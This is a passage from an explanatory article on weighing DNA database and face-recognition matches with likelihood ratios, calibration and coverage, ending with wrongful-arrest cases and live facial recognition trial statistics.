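US appeal courts have largely sided with those who would report p, the random match probability. In *United States v. Jenkins* (2005), the District of Columbia's highest court allowed prosecutors to present it after a database search. The court held that the experts agreed on the arithmetic and differed only over which figure was relevant, a question for the courts. The California Supreme Court also allowed p in *People v. Nelson* (2008). Puckett's jury heard the figure of 1 in 1.1 million, but the judge excluded the figure of 1 in 3, and the jury convicted him.

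According to *Searching DNA databases* (Oxford University Press), how to present these statistics is still disputed, and defence lawyers often ask to multiply the match probability, p, by the size of the database, N. The article favours reporting p, because N × p measures the chance of getting a hit somewhere in the database.

Reporting p alone is risky, however, if jurors misread it. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy will take 1 in 1.1 million as the chance that Puckett is innocent, and so believe that he is almost certainly guilty. A juror who makes the same mistake with 1 in 3 will put that chance at about a third. If there were 2 million equally likely sources, the chance that someone else left the DNA was 60%, so the juror given 1 in 3, the supposedly wrong statistic, would be far closer.

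But the lower figure can mislead just as badly in another case. Suppose the other evidence gives a defendant odds of 1 to 10 before the jury hears about the DNA. Multiplying by 1.1 million raises these to 110,000 to 1. If the jurors hear that the match has an LR of 3.25 and apply it to the defendant, they will arrive at a probability of about 25%. Donnelly and Friedman's main practical objection is that Stockmarr's LR works only with the prior odds that the source is in the database, which jurors have no reason to think about.

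A third option is to tell the jury how many other people would match. In Puckett's case, an expert could have said that among 1.66 million untested people, one or two others would probably have the same profile. Jurors could then ask what evidence singles out Puckett from them. The expert would need a defensible estimate of how many people could have left the stain, and the two sides may well disagree about that.

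Mentioning the search creates another problem, because jurors may guess that a man in a police database has a criminal record. Donnelly and Friedman describe how American courts had handled this with fingerprints. An Illinois court ruled in 1992 that the value of the fingerprint evidence outweighed the harm from a vague hint of some past offence. A Pennsylvania court stressed in 1979 that the jury had not learned how the police came to make the comparison. Balding and Donnelly point out that an expert cannot easily explain the 1996 correction, which multiplies by N, without mentioning the database. Some defendants will want the jury to know about the search anyway, so they can argue that the DNA match influenced later witnesses.

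### Relatives and laboratory error

The calculations so far assume that the untested people are unrelated to the suspect. Full siblings inherit the same pair of DNA variants at any one place a quarter of the time, so a brother would match at all nine places through inheritance alone about once in 262,000. Counting chance agreement as well makes a match more likely. Even so, an untested brother would barely affect Puckett's odds, because the untested strangers already include an average of 1.5 chance matches.

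With a fuller profile, relatives can matter more than everyone else combined. Suppose p is 1 in a trillion for a stranger and 1 in 300,000 for a brother. One untested brother then contributes twice as many expected matches as 1.66 million untested strangers. If he was as likely as anyone else to have left the stain, he is the main alternative to the suspect, and police can often settle the matter by testing him.

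Laboratory error also matters most when p is tiny. A laboratory can contaminate a sample or mislabel a tube, and Donnelly and Friedman note that such errors are often far more plausible than a chance match. If e is the probability that an error would make this particular innocent man match, the LR for a suspect tested on his own is about 1/(p + e). If p is 1 in a trillion and e is 1 in 10 million, the LR falls from a trillion to about 10 million. In a search that leaves 1.66 million people untested, the odds that the suspect is the source then fall from about 600,000 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

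The relevant error rate is the chance of an error that would implicate this particular suspect, which may be much smaller than the laboratory's overall rate. Donnelly and Friedman compare it to a lottery, where an announcer may occasionally misread the winning number but is very unlikely to misread it as yours. They add that such an error can be less likely in a database search than in a confirmation case, where the same laboratory may handle the crime sample and the suspect's sample in the same week. A database profile often comes from another laboratory and another year, so there are fewer chances for one sample to contaminate the other.

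Errors can also make a search miss the true source. The benefit of ruling people out depends on the assumption that the source would have matched if he had been in the database. Balding and Donnelly show that this benefit shrinks if the laboratory sometimes misses a true match, but some remains as long as a non-match makes a person less likely to be the source.

### Applying the DNA arguments to AI searches

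The dispute now matters somewhat less for DNA itself. A full modern profile is so rare that chance matches are a minor worry even in the FBI's national system, which held about 20 million profiles in 2021, according to Pawitan. Puckett's case, which involved a partial profile, fell between this situation and Pollanen's searches, where many false hits were expected. Many AI searches also fall between the two.

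The reasoning about hypotheses applies to any trace search, whether the trace is a stain, a face or an account name. An overseer assessing one candidate should not both divide by N and lower the prior because the candidate came from a search, since that counts the same weakness twice.

AI searches usually lack a known p. DNA analysts know roughly how common each variant is in a population. Variants at different places in the genome are close to independent, so analysts can multiply their frequencies to calculate how rare a whole profile is, even one that nobody has seen before. Nobody can do this for a face. How often strangers resemble a blurred image depends on the image, the program, and the age, sex and ancestry of the people in the pool. A false-match rate measured on clear portraits may be far too low for a dark still from a shop camera. If the true rate is ten times the published one,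 the LR is ten times too high, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

A failure to match is also weaker evidence in a face search than in a DNA search. DNA that differs from the stain excludes a person almost completely, but a face program may miss the right man because he had turned his head. Suppose Puckett's search had used a method that had the same p but missed the true source half the time. He would have been only half as likely to match if he was the source, and the 337,999 people who did not match would remain possible sources. The probability that he was the source would fall from 40% to about 23%.

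Finally, a DNA search can return no match, whereas a face search with no threshold always returns a candidate. Suppose a face search program always ranks the right person first when he is in the pool, and the operator sees only the top name. That name is no evidence that the source is in the pool. With a database of 338,000 people and 2 million equally likely sources, the top candidate is the right man 17% of the time, which is the share of possible sources who are in the database. To say more, the operator needs to know how close the likeness is and how often a wrong candidate would look as good, which means finding a likelihood ratio (LR) for the score.

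## Turning an AI system's score into a probability

Suppose a face search gives its top candidate a similarity score of 0.61. To interpret that score, testers need to know how often two pictures of the same person get such a score, and how often pictures of two different people do. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio (LR) for the score. An investigator can then combine it with the LRs of the other candidates and the chance that the right person is in the pool to get the probability that the top candidate is the right person.

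### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Testers start with pairs of pictures already known to show either the same person or two different people. Suppose they run 10,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs through the program. A score between 0.60 and 0.62 comes up for 500 of the same-person pairs, or 5%, and for 50 of the different-person pairs, or 0.05%. Such a score is 100 times as common when the pictures show the same person, so its LR is 100.

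Knowing the score gives a different LR from knowing only that the program returned a hit. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and 90% of same-person pairs and 0.2% of different-person pairs reach it. A hit then has an LR of 450 (90% divided by 0.2%). In this example, a candidate who only just passes has an LR of 100, which is lower because most same-person pairs that pass have scores well above 0.60.

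Small samples make the ratios vary erratically from one score range to the next. If the range from 0.62 to 0.64 contained 400 same-person pairs and 50 different-person pairs, its LR would be 80, lower than the LR for the range below. Isotonic regression removes such reversals by assuming only that a higher score never means a lower LR. It merges neighbouring ranges that are out of order, so here every score from 0.60 to 0.64 would get an LR of 90. Many laboratories instead use logistic regression to fit a smooth curve.

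The test pairs have to resemble the case, but a test can lose its hardest images without anyone noticing. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026), a commercial system at its default setting could not find a face in 22% of the test images. Most of the failures involved small faces in camera stills and video. Changing one setting cut the failure rate to 3.3%.

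### Checking the calibration

In a well-calibrated system, an LR of 100 turns up 100 times as often for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. Testers can check this on pairs that they did not use to build the conversion. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

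A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always reports an LR of 1 scores 1. Confident mistakes raise this score the most. A different-source pair with an LR of 2 adds 1.6 to the sum that is averaged over different-source pairs, while one with an LR of 100 adds 6.7.

A high Cllr can mean that the system separates the two kinds of pair poorly, or that it separates them well but assigns them the wrong LRs. If a programmer multiplied every LR by ten, the ranking of the pairs would stay the same but the calibration would be wrong. To tell these problems apart, testers apply isotonic regression to the same test results and calculate Cllr again. The new value measures separation, and the difference between the old and new values measures calibration error.

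There is no agreed value for a good Cllr. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 136 publications in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* and found values for face comparison from 0.12 to 1.66. A system with a Cllr above 1 does worse than one that gives no useful information. The values are hard to compare because researchers used different collections of images.

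Geradts tested eight face recognition systems on 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups, making 689,484 comparisons. The commercial system had a Cllr of 0.127 on simulated camera stills and 0.347 on simulated video. With the threshold set so that one in 1,000 different-person pairs would pass, it missed 17% of same-person pairs on the stills and 44% on video.

These averages conceal a bias. Geradts first used a single conversion from score to LR for everyone. The resulting LRs were too high by a factor of about 2 for Indonesian faces and too low by a factor of about 2.6 for northern European faces, relative to the average group across seven systems. If a suspect belongs to one of the groups whose LRs are most inflated, the correct LR might be only 500 when the reported LR is 1,000.

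Computer-generated faces can exaggerate such differences, because image generators make some groups look more alike than others. Geradts therefore repeated the test on two collections of real photographs. In both, LRs were too high for Indian faces and too low for white faces. The gap between the most overstated and most understated groups was 6- to 15-fold in one collection, depending on the system, but about twofold in the other, which had clearer pictures. Converting scores separately for each group did not improve the overall Cllr, and the laboratory would have to know which group a suspect belongs to.

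### How large an LR a test can support

Singling out one person in a search of a million takes a very large LR, and test data are thinnest at that end of the scale. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, demonstrated this with simulated fingerprints. They used a program to score 10,000 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. Same-finger scores reached 227, but no different-finger pair scored above 36. For a score of 37, dividing the two observed rates means dividing by zero, so the data put a lower limit on the LR but no upper limit.

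If none of 100,000 different-source pairs reaches the score, the true rate could still be above zero. If it were 3 in 100,000, testers would still see no such pair about 5% of the time. If the true source reaches the score 90% of the time, the test therefore supports a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 30,000. To support an LR of a million in the same way, testers would need about 3.3 million different-source pairs, none of which reached the score. They would need even more if the pairs reused the same people, because such pairs are not independent. For this reason, Geradts used a method that keeps the reported LRs within what the data support.

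The choice of curve matters even where data are plentiful. Lund and Iyer compared measurements of glass from a broken window and from a suspect, using three versions of a textbook curve. The versions differed only in how much they smoothed the data on other windows, yet they gave LRs of 196, 184 and 72.

Experts who report in words need test data too. In a study by NIST, 57 facial examiners judged 20 pairs of photographs. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) used the spread of their answers to calculate an LR for each pair. The highest was about 27, for a pair that 30 examiners had rated as "strong support" for the same person. Some forensic scales equate that phrase with an LR of 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers conclude that examiners' wording overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude.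 The test's design may explain part of the gap, since only eight pairs showed different people and the organisers had considered difficulty when choosing the pictures.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the pool

Some programs adjust a candidate's score to show how far it stands out from the others in the search. Suppose two photographs have a raw similarity of 0.60. If the closest other candidates in the pool average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the adjusted score is 6. If the pool is full of lookalikes who average 0.45, with the same standard deviation, the adjusted score is 3. Because the same two photographs can get different adjusted scores, a table made from one-to-one comparisons cannot convert both scores into the right LR.

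Geradts tried a milder version of this adjustment, which compares each score with a fixed set of 600 other faces. On surveillance pictures of 130 real people, it worked almost as well as a conversion based on those pictures themselves, and about 0.5% of different-person pairs got an LR above 1. When the adjustment used only the 100 most similar faces, 4% to 7% did. In a search of a million strangers, the first rate would give about 5,000 people misleading LRs, and the second would give them to at least 40,000.

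Testers can instead calibrate the whole search. They search for people who are in the pool and for people who are not, and record how often each kind of search returns a top score as high as the one in the case. Suppose that when the person sought is in the pool, he comes top with such a score in 60% of searches, and that when he is not, someone else does so in 2%. The LR is then 30. If there was a 50% chance that he was in the pool, the odds that the top candidate is the person sought are 30 to 1, ignoring cases where a lookalike outranks him.

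That LR already accounts for the size of the pool. An investigator who also gave the candidate a prior of one in a million would count the size twice. It is the same mistake as dividing a DNA match's LR by the number of profiles and also lowering the prior.

### A limit on large LRs for the wrong person

If a system's LRs are correct, very few wrong people can get large ones. Let S(e) be the probability of a result e if the candidate is the source, and G(e) its probability if he is not. The LR is S(e)/G(e). For any result with an LR of t or more, G(e) is therefore at most S(e)/t. Adding up all such results gives

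P(LR ≥ t, if not the source) ≤ P(LR ≥ t, if the source) / t ≤ 1/t

The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. So a person who is not the source has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an LR of 1,000 or more. Among N such people, the expected number who reach an LR of t or more is at most N/t, whether or not their scores are independent. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic Identification*, prove the closely related result that the average LR of people who are not the source is exactly 1, provided that such people could produce any result the source could.

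Overseers can use this limit to test the program without knowing how it works. They can search a pool of a million for 100 people who are not in it and count the hits with an LR of at least a million. If the LRs are right, they should find no more than about 100. A count of 1,000 would mean that LRs at that level overstate the evidence at least tenfold on average.

The limit applies to people from the population used to calculate the LR, usually unrelated strangers. Correct LRs would exceed 100 for at most 1% of these strangers, but when Geradts compared pairs of computer-generated lookalikes, between 7% and 9% of the pairs got an LR above 100. A brother in the pool, or a man of the same age and build, can therefore get a much higher LR than the limit suggests.

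### From likelihood ratios to a posterior probability

Even a large LR may leave a candidate unlikely to be the source, as it did for the man who was one of 5 million possible sources. In a face search, the investigator also has to consider the other candidates' scores and the possibility that none of them is the right person.

Slooten and Meester give a formula for this. They developed it for familial searching, where a laboratory looks in a DNA database for relatives of an unknown offender, but it also covers searches for the offender himself. Let r_i be candidate i's LR and π_i the prior probability that he is the source. Let π_0 be the probability that the source is not in the pool. Then

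probability that candidate i is the source = r_i × π_i / (r_1 × π_1 + r_2 × π_2 + … + r_N × π_N + π_0)

Each term measures how well one explanation fits the whole set of scores. If candidate i is the source, those scores are r_i times as probable as they would be if nobody in the pool were the source. The explanation that the source is not in the pool is compared with itself, so its LR is 1 and its term is just π_0. The formula assumes that each candidate's score depends only on whether he is the source, which is another reason not to use scores that depend on the rest of the pool.

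Suppose a pool holds a million equally likely candidates and has a coverage of 50%, so each has a prior of 1 in 2 million. The top candidate has an LR of 1,000,000, the runner-up has 200,000, and the others' LRs add up to 300,000. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.5 for the top candidate, 0.1 for the runner-up and 0.15 for the rest. The chance that the source is outside the pool adds 0.5, for a total of 1.25. The top candidate's probability is 0.5/1.25, or 40%.

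| Explanation | LR | Probability at 50% coverage | Probability at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top candidate is the source | 1,000,000 | 40% | 9.5% |
| The runner-up is the source | 200,000 | 8% | 1.9% |
| One of the other candidates is the source | 300,000 in total | 12% | 2.9% |
| The source is not in the pool | 1 | 40% | 86% |

Lowering the coverage to 10% leaves the scores unchanged but cuts the top candidate's probability to about 9.5%. Raising it to 100% would bring his probability to only 67%, because the runner-up and the others would remain possible.

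The total of the LRs shows whether the search has found evidence that the source is in the pool. People who are not the source have an average LR of 1, so the LRs of a million such people should total about a million. The total here is 1.5 million, an average of 1.5. When all candidates have equal priors, that average is the LR for the source being in the pool. One man has an LR of a million, but the search has raised the probability that the source is in the pool only from 50% to 60%.

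Slooten and Meester checked the expected total on 99,979 profiles from the Dutch national DNA database. They generated 100 artificial DNA profiles, which had no relatives in the database, and compared each with everyone in it. For each artificial profile, the parent-child LRs added up to 102,200 on average, and the sibling LRs to 93,500. They also added artificial siblings to the database to see where the siblings would rank. The true sibling came first only 31% of the time and ranked in the top 100 about 73% of the time.

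### Where coverage and priors come from

Coverage depends on who is in the database and who could have left the trace. A database of arrest photographs may cover professional burglars well and first-time offenders hardly at all. Police could estimate coverage from the share of offenders in past cases who were already in the database. Cases solved by face searches would give too high a figure, because those searches can only identify people in the database, so cases solved in other ways, such as by arrest at the scene, are a better guide.

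The estimate will still be rough, so an investigator should try several values for coverage. In the example above, the top candidate has a 26% probability if coverage is 30%, and 57% if it is 80%. If these probabilities would lead to different decisions, the investigator needs better evidence about coverage, or evidence about the man that doesn't come from the face search.

Candidates can have different priors. Slooten and Meester suggest that the priors could reflect age and geography, and their formula then ranks people by likelihood ratio times prior. A man who lives near the scene may rank above someone with a higher score who lives 300 miles away. Hallema (2025), in *Forensic Evidence Interpretation Using Likelihood Ratios*, uses DNA cases to show that ignoring priors or assuming they are equal can lead to misleading conclusions.

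Information used to narrow the pool is already reflected in each person's prior, so it must not be counted again. Suppose police limit a search of a million people to the 100,000 who live in the county where the crime took place, believing that if the source is among the million, there is an 80% chance that he lives there. The coverage falls from 50% to 40%, but each remaining person's prior rises eightfold, from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 250,000.

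Suppose the top candidate in this smaller pool has an LR of a million and the others' LRs add up to 100,000. Multiplying by the priors gives 4 for him and 0.4 for the others, and the chance that the source is outside the smaller pool adds 0.6. The total is 5, so the probability that he is the source is 4/5, or 80%. Everyone in the pool lives in the county, so his address adds no further evidence. A detective who multiplied his odds by eight again because he lives there would wrongly raise the probability to 97%.

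The same mistake can be hidden in an LR. If testers compared pictures of random strangers, about half of the pairs would show a man and a woman, and hardly any of these would score high. Part of the LR would then reflect only that the candidate is a man. If police have also removed all women from the pool, they count his sex twice, which roughly doubles his odds. The testers should compare men with men instead.

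### Confidence figures from language models

An AI agent built on a language model may report that it is "95% confident" that two online accounts belong to the same person. This figure can be a posterior probability only if it accounts for coverage and every rival candidate. An overseer can treat it as a score and find its likelihood ratio by testing.

Suppose testers give the model 1,000 pairs of accounts that belong to the same person and 1,000 pairs that do not. It gives a 95% probability of a match to 400 of the same-person pairs and 20 of the others. Of those 420 pairs, 400 (95%) are true matches, so the model is calibrated at 95% in this test. A 95% score has an LR of 20.

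Suppose the agent now compares one account with 10,000 others, and there is a 50% chance that one of them belongs to the same person. The model will assign a 95% probability to about 200 wrong accounts. It will assign 95% to the right account in 40% of the searches that include it, or 20% of all searches. Only about 1 in 1,000 of the accounts assigned 95% will therefore be correct. The model's confidence was accurate in the test because half of the test pairs were true matches. Almost none of the pairs in the search are, so the same figure is far too high there.

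The test accounts also need to resemble those in the case. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), a paper on deciding whether one person wrote two texts, recommends validation data as close to the case conditions as possible. Results from long essays may not apply well to short posts. A new model version or a reworded prompt may change how often the model reports 95%, so testers would have to measure the LR again.

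### The expert's LR and the decision-maker's

In forensic science, the expert often supplies the likelihood ratio (LR) and the court supplies the prior. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes among the bodies that support LRs. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes widespread adoption of LRs in face comparison, in place of conclusions such as "it is a match".

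Lund and Iyer, statisticians at NIST, object to the step where a juror multiplies the expert's LR by their own prior. Bayes' rule describes how one person should revise their own beliefs, but this step mixes two people's judgements. The expert has chosen which people count as possible sources, which test data to use and which curve to fit, and the juror might reject some of those choices.

*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) proposes that jurors treat the expert's report as a new piece of evidence. A juror would ask how often this expert says "identified" when it is true and how often when it is false. In one example, a juror knows nothing about the expert except that true identifications are more likely than false ones. The word "identified" then has a likelihood ratio of only 2.

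Suppose the expert has also said "identified" in 95% of tests where it was true and 5% of tests where it was false. Starting from the same assumptions, 20 tests of each kind would raise the juror's LR to about 10, and 100 of each to about 16. With more tests, the LR would approach 19 (95% divided by 5%). An AI system with no record of tests on cases like the present one should likewise have little influence, however large an LR it outputs.

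Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, a reply to a paper of the same title, defend the LR as the only logical measure of the value of evidence. They imagine adding an irrelevant fact to the evidence, such as the result of a coin toss. This halves the probability of the evidence under both hypotheses but cannot change its value. Any measure unaffected by such additions must depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Lund and Iyer accept that a person weighing evidence needs an LR, but answer that the argument concerns one person's probabilities and gives no reason to adopt somebody else's.

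Other critics, Gittelson and colleagues, agreed that decision-makers must form their own likelihood ratio but said nobody had ever claimed otherwise. Lund and Iyer responded with examples from forensic writing, including advice that an expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". A juror who heard this would probably use the expert's number unchanged.

The disagreement matters less when every reasonable method gives about the same LR. Lund and Iyer expect this for good DNA samples from one or a few people. For a blurred face, the LR may vary widely with the choice of curve and test pictures. In the 40% example, the top candidate's LR was a million. An LR of 300,000 would lower his probability to 17%, and an LR of 3 million would raise it to 67%. An overseer needs to see that range and the test results behind it.

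Some lawyers also object that LRs take over the jury's task and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci (2025), in *Algorithms on Trial*, attributes this objection to misunderstandings about what forensic experts do and what the presumption means. An LR leaves the question of guilt to the jury, unless jurors commit the prosecutor's fallacy and treat the LR as the answer.

### Bayes' rule before a jury

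In the English rape case *R v Adams*, jurors had to do the calculation themselves. The DNA evidence implicated Denis Adams, but nearly all the other evidence suggested he was innocent. The prosecution put the chance of a random match at 1 in 200 million. The defence argued for 1 in 20 million, or perhaps even 1 in 2 million, and called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain Bayes' rule to the jury.

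The choice of figure could have decided the case. Suppose a juror thought at first that 200,000 men were equally likely to have committed the crime. The victim had said that Adams did not fit her description, and the juror might think this nine times as likely if he was innocent. The juror might also think his girlfriend's alibi twice as likely if he was innocent. With the prosecution's figure, the odds of guilt would be about 56 to 1, a probability of 98%. With a figure of 1 in 2 million, the probability would be 36%. Neither calculation allows for his half-brother, a man in his twenties whose DNA nobody tested.

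The jury convicted Adams, but in 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they did not want to use Bayes' rule. For the retrial, experts from both sides wrote a questionnaire together. Jurors could use it to estimate, for example, how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. They could then combine their estimates with a formula. The jury convicted him again. The Court of Appeal rejected his second appeal and strongly criticised the use of Bayes' rule in the courtroom.

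The court preferred to tell jurors how many other people would match, which could also have been done in Puckett's case. With a match probability of 1 in 20 million, two or three other people would match in Britain, if its population is 60 million. An expert could present a face score in the same way. If one stranger in 100,000 would score as high as the suspect, the expert could tell jurors that about 600 other people in the country would too.

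## Police face searches and what their matches are worth

Police use face recognition in two ways. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares an image of an unknown person, often a still from a crime scene, with a large file of photographs. In live recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. A retrospective search is a trace search for the one person in the image. Live recognition is a kind of screening, because none or several of the passers-by may be on the watchlist.

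### How a retrospective search produces a name

The investigator picks the clearest available image of the unknown face. The program compares it with every photograph in the pool and lists the closest candidates in order of similarity. An examiner then compares each candidate with the unknown face, feature by feature. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on low-resolution faces, quotes police guidelines that call this review "arguably the most important" step.

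The score threshold determines how many candidates the examiner sees. In his talk *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at NIST, gave the example of a search that returns eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. The examiner sees only the first candidate at a threshold of 3.0, but all eight at a threshold of zero, which NIST calls the investigation setting.

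A search with a threshold of zero always returns a candidate, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%. Police have reason to accept this because a poor image lowers even the right person's score, and a strict threshold might exclude that person. In Grother's example, the second candidate scored 2.998 and would have fallen just below the stricter threshold.

### What the NIST results measure

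NIST's leaderboard uses a threshold that holds the FPIR at 0.3%, according to a talk by the face recognition company ROC. NIST then records how often each program misses people who are in the pool. In an earlier round of the test, reported by ID Tech, a program from the company IDEMIA missed 0.16% of people in a pool of 1.6 million police portraits and 0.35% in a pool of the same size containing visa and border photographs.

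Programs have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its latest entry made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry, and that it came first in searches of 12 million police portraits. In the investigation setting in March 2025, even the program that placed 11th put the right person first in 99.93% of searches comparing webcam images with 1.6 million police portraits, according to Biometric Update.

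Under such conditions, a hit is strong evidence. With a miss rate of 0.16% and an FPIR of 0.3%, a hit is about 333 times as likely when the person sought is in the pool as when they are not. Even if only 10% of the people police search for are in the pool, the odds that a hit is right are about 37 to 1, or 97%.

Grother also tested ten programs on himself. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a pool of 12 million other people and searched with later, harder pictures. Programs ranked him first, with a high score, even from a 2014 photograph taken in full profile. They still failed on a few pictures. One produced only a weak match, and one program ranked him 15th when searching with another.

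He says a face recognition search will succeed every time if police use a recent leading program, the right person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He adds further caveats, including one about twins.

Surveillance stills often fail the image-quality condition. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent portraits of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. An earlier NIST test used video of people who did not have to look at the camera, and searched pools of up to 48,000 people. The more accurate programs identified between about 60% and more than 99% of the people in the video, depending on the conditions, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*. Today's programs would do better,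 but FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* still describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure.

Poor images cause false hits as well as misses. Grother showed that a picture of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high match score against a stranger's photo, and that both kinds of error become more common as a head turns away from the camera. The rate of false hits also depends on who is in the pool. At one fixed threshold, a program he tested wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of young men from eastern Europe but 1 in 1,550 pairs from west Africa.

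Suppose the image is a dark still. The program finds the right person in 60% of the searches where he is in the pool, and returns a false hit in 10% of the searches where he is not. A hit is now only six times as likely when he is in the pool as when he is not. With the same 10% coverage, a hit is right 40% of the time. Now suppose the operator removes the threshold and takes the top name from every search. If the right person comes first in 70% of the searches where he is in the pool, the top name is right only 7% of the time.

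### Ninth of 243 candidates

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft from a shop, after a face search returned 243 candidates and ranked him ninth. He sued the city in 2021 and settled for $300,000 in 2024, according to the commentary site ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026).

The program ranked Williams's photograph as the ninth-closest match to the thief. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the thief was in the pool, and that the right person ranks ninth in 1% of searches where he is in the pool. A ninth-ranked candidate would then have a 0.5% chance of being the thief, before anyone considered his score or any other evidence.

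Raising that probability to even odds would take other evidence with a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 200. The highest LR that Aggadi and colleagues calculated for the judgements of trained facial examiners was about 27, which would raise the probability only to about 12%. When an examiner picks the ninth face from a list, that judgement is therefore usually far too weak to give even odds that the face is the right one.

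Later in 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said at a public meeting that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it by itself, which his department's policy already prohibited. The figure was a rough estimate, not a test result, though critics often quote it as the program's error rate.

His estimate is compatible with NIST's results. If 10% of the people in crime images were in the pool and the program ranked them first 40% of the time, the top name would be right in 4% of searches and wrong in 96%. The same program could still rank the right person first in 99.9% of searches that used good portraits of people known to be in the pool.

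### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts. The neighbouring West Fargo police, who were investigating a similar case, ran the photograph on a fake ID, rather than an image of the suspect herself, through Clearview AI. The program returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a potential lead, according to her complaint, as reported in ABC News's *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

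West Fargo police passed on the lead at Fargo's request. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). He pointed out that a person who uses a fake ID is not necessarily the person pictured on it.

So even a correct match would have identified only the woman on the card. Suppose a detective was 90% sure the card showed Lipps and thought there was a 50% chance the fraudster had used her own picture. The probability that Lipps was the fraudster would be 45%, before considering other evidence. A perfect face search would raise it only to 50%.

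A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). He wrote in court documents that she appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, as PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Her complaint disputes the resemblance, citing differences in build, facial features and tattoos.

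US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting, according to A&E (2026). Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, and then sent her to North Dakota, where she first appeared in court on 31 October. The detective did not know she was in the state until 5 December, according to the police account in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. He interviewed her later that month. Her lawyer supplied bank records placing her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December, and the jail released her the next day, by which time she had lost her home and her car.

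The bank records already existed when the detective asked for a warrant, and they were independent of the face match.

West Fargo police had the same hit but said they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

In March 2026 Zibolski acknowledged mistakes and barred his officers from using other departments' face recognition. He also sent the surveillance photographs to the state's face database, eight months after the arrest. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. In her complaint, she does not accuse the detective of running the face search himself. Fargo denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

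### Live recognition and its two error rates

In live recognition, a camera captures a passing face and the program compares it with the watchlist. If a score exceeds the threshold, the program alerts nearby officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. Otherwise it sends no alert, so most people walk past without any officer seeing a name.

Western Australia's police ran a trial of live facial recognition from June to October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 places. Their *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. The police divide the nine wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065%, or about 1 in 153,000. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.1%, or about 1 in 32.

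Both figures are right, but they matter to different people. Someone who is not on the list and walks past the van has about a 1 in 153,000 chance of setting off a false alert. An officer looking at an alert needs the second figure, which means about 97% of alerts were correct. The rates differ nearly 5,000-fold because only about 1 face in 4,700 produced any alert.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
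|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| London's Metropolitan Police, September 2024–September 2025 | More than 3 million | Roughly 2,000 (estimate) | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | About 0.6% |
| British Transport Police, pilot reported in June 2026 | More than 330,000 | 1 | 1 | About 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The London police reported that 0.0003% of faces triggered a false alert, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. South West Londoner found that 0.56% of the force's alerts in 2025 were false, down from 87.5% in 2020. At that 2025 rate, ten false alerts would imply roughly 2,000 alerts in total, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same months.

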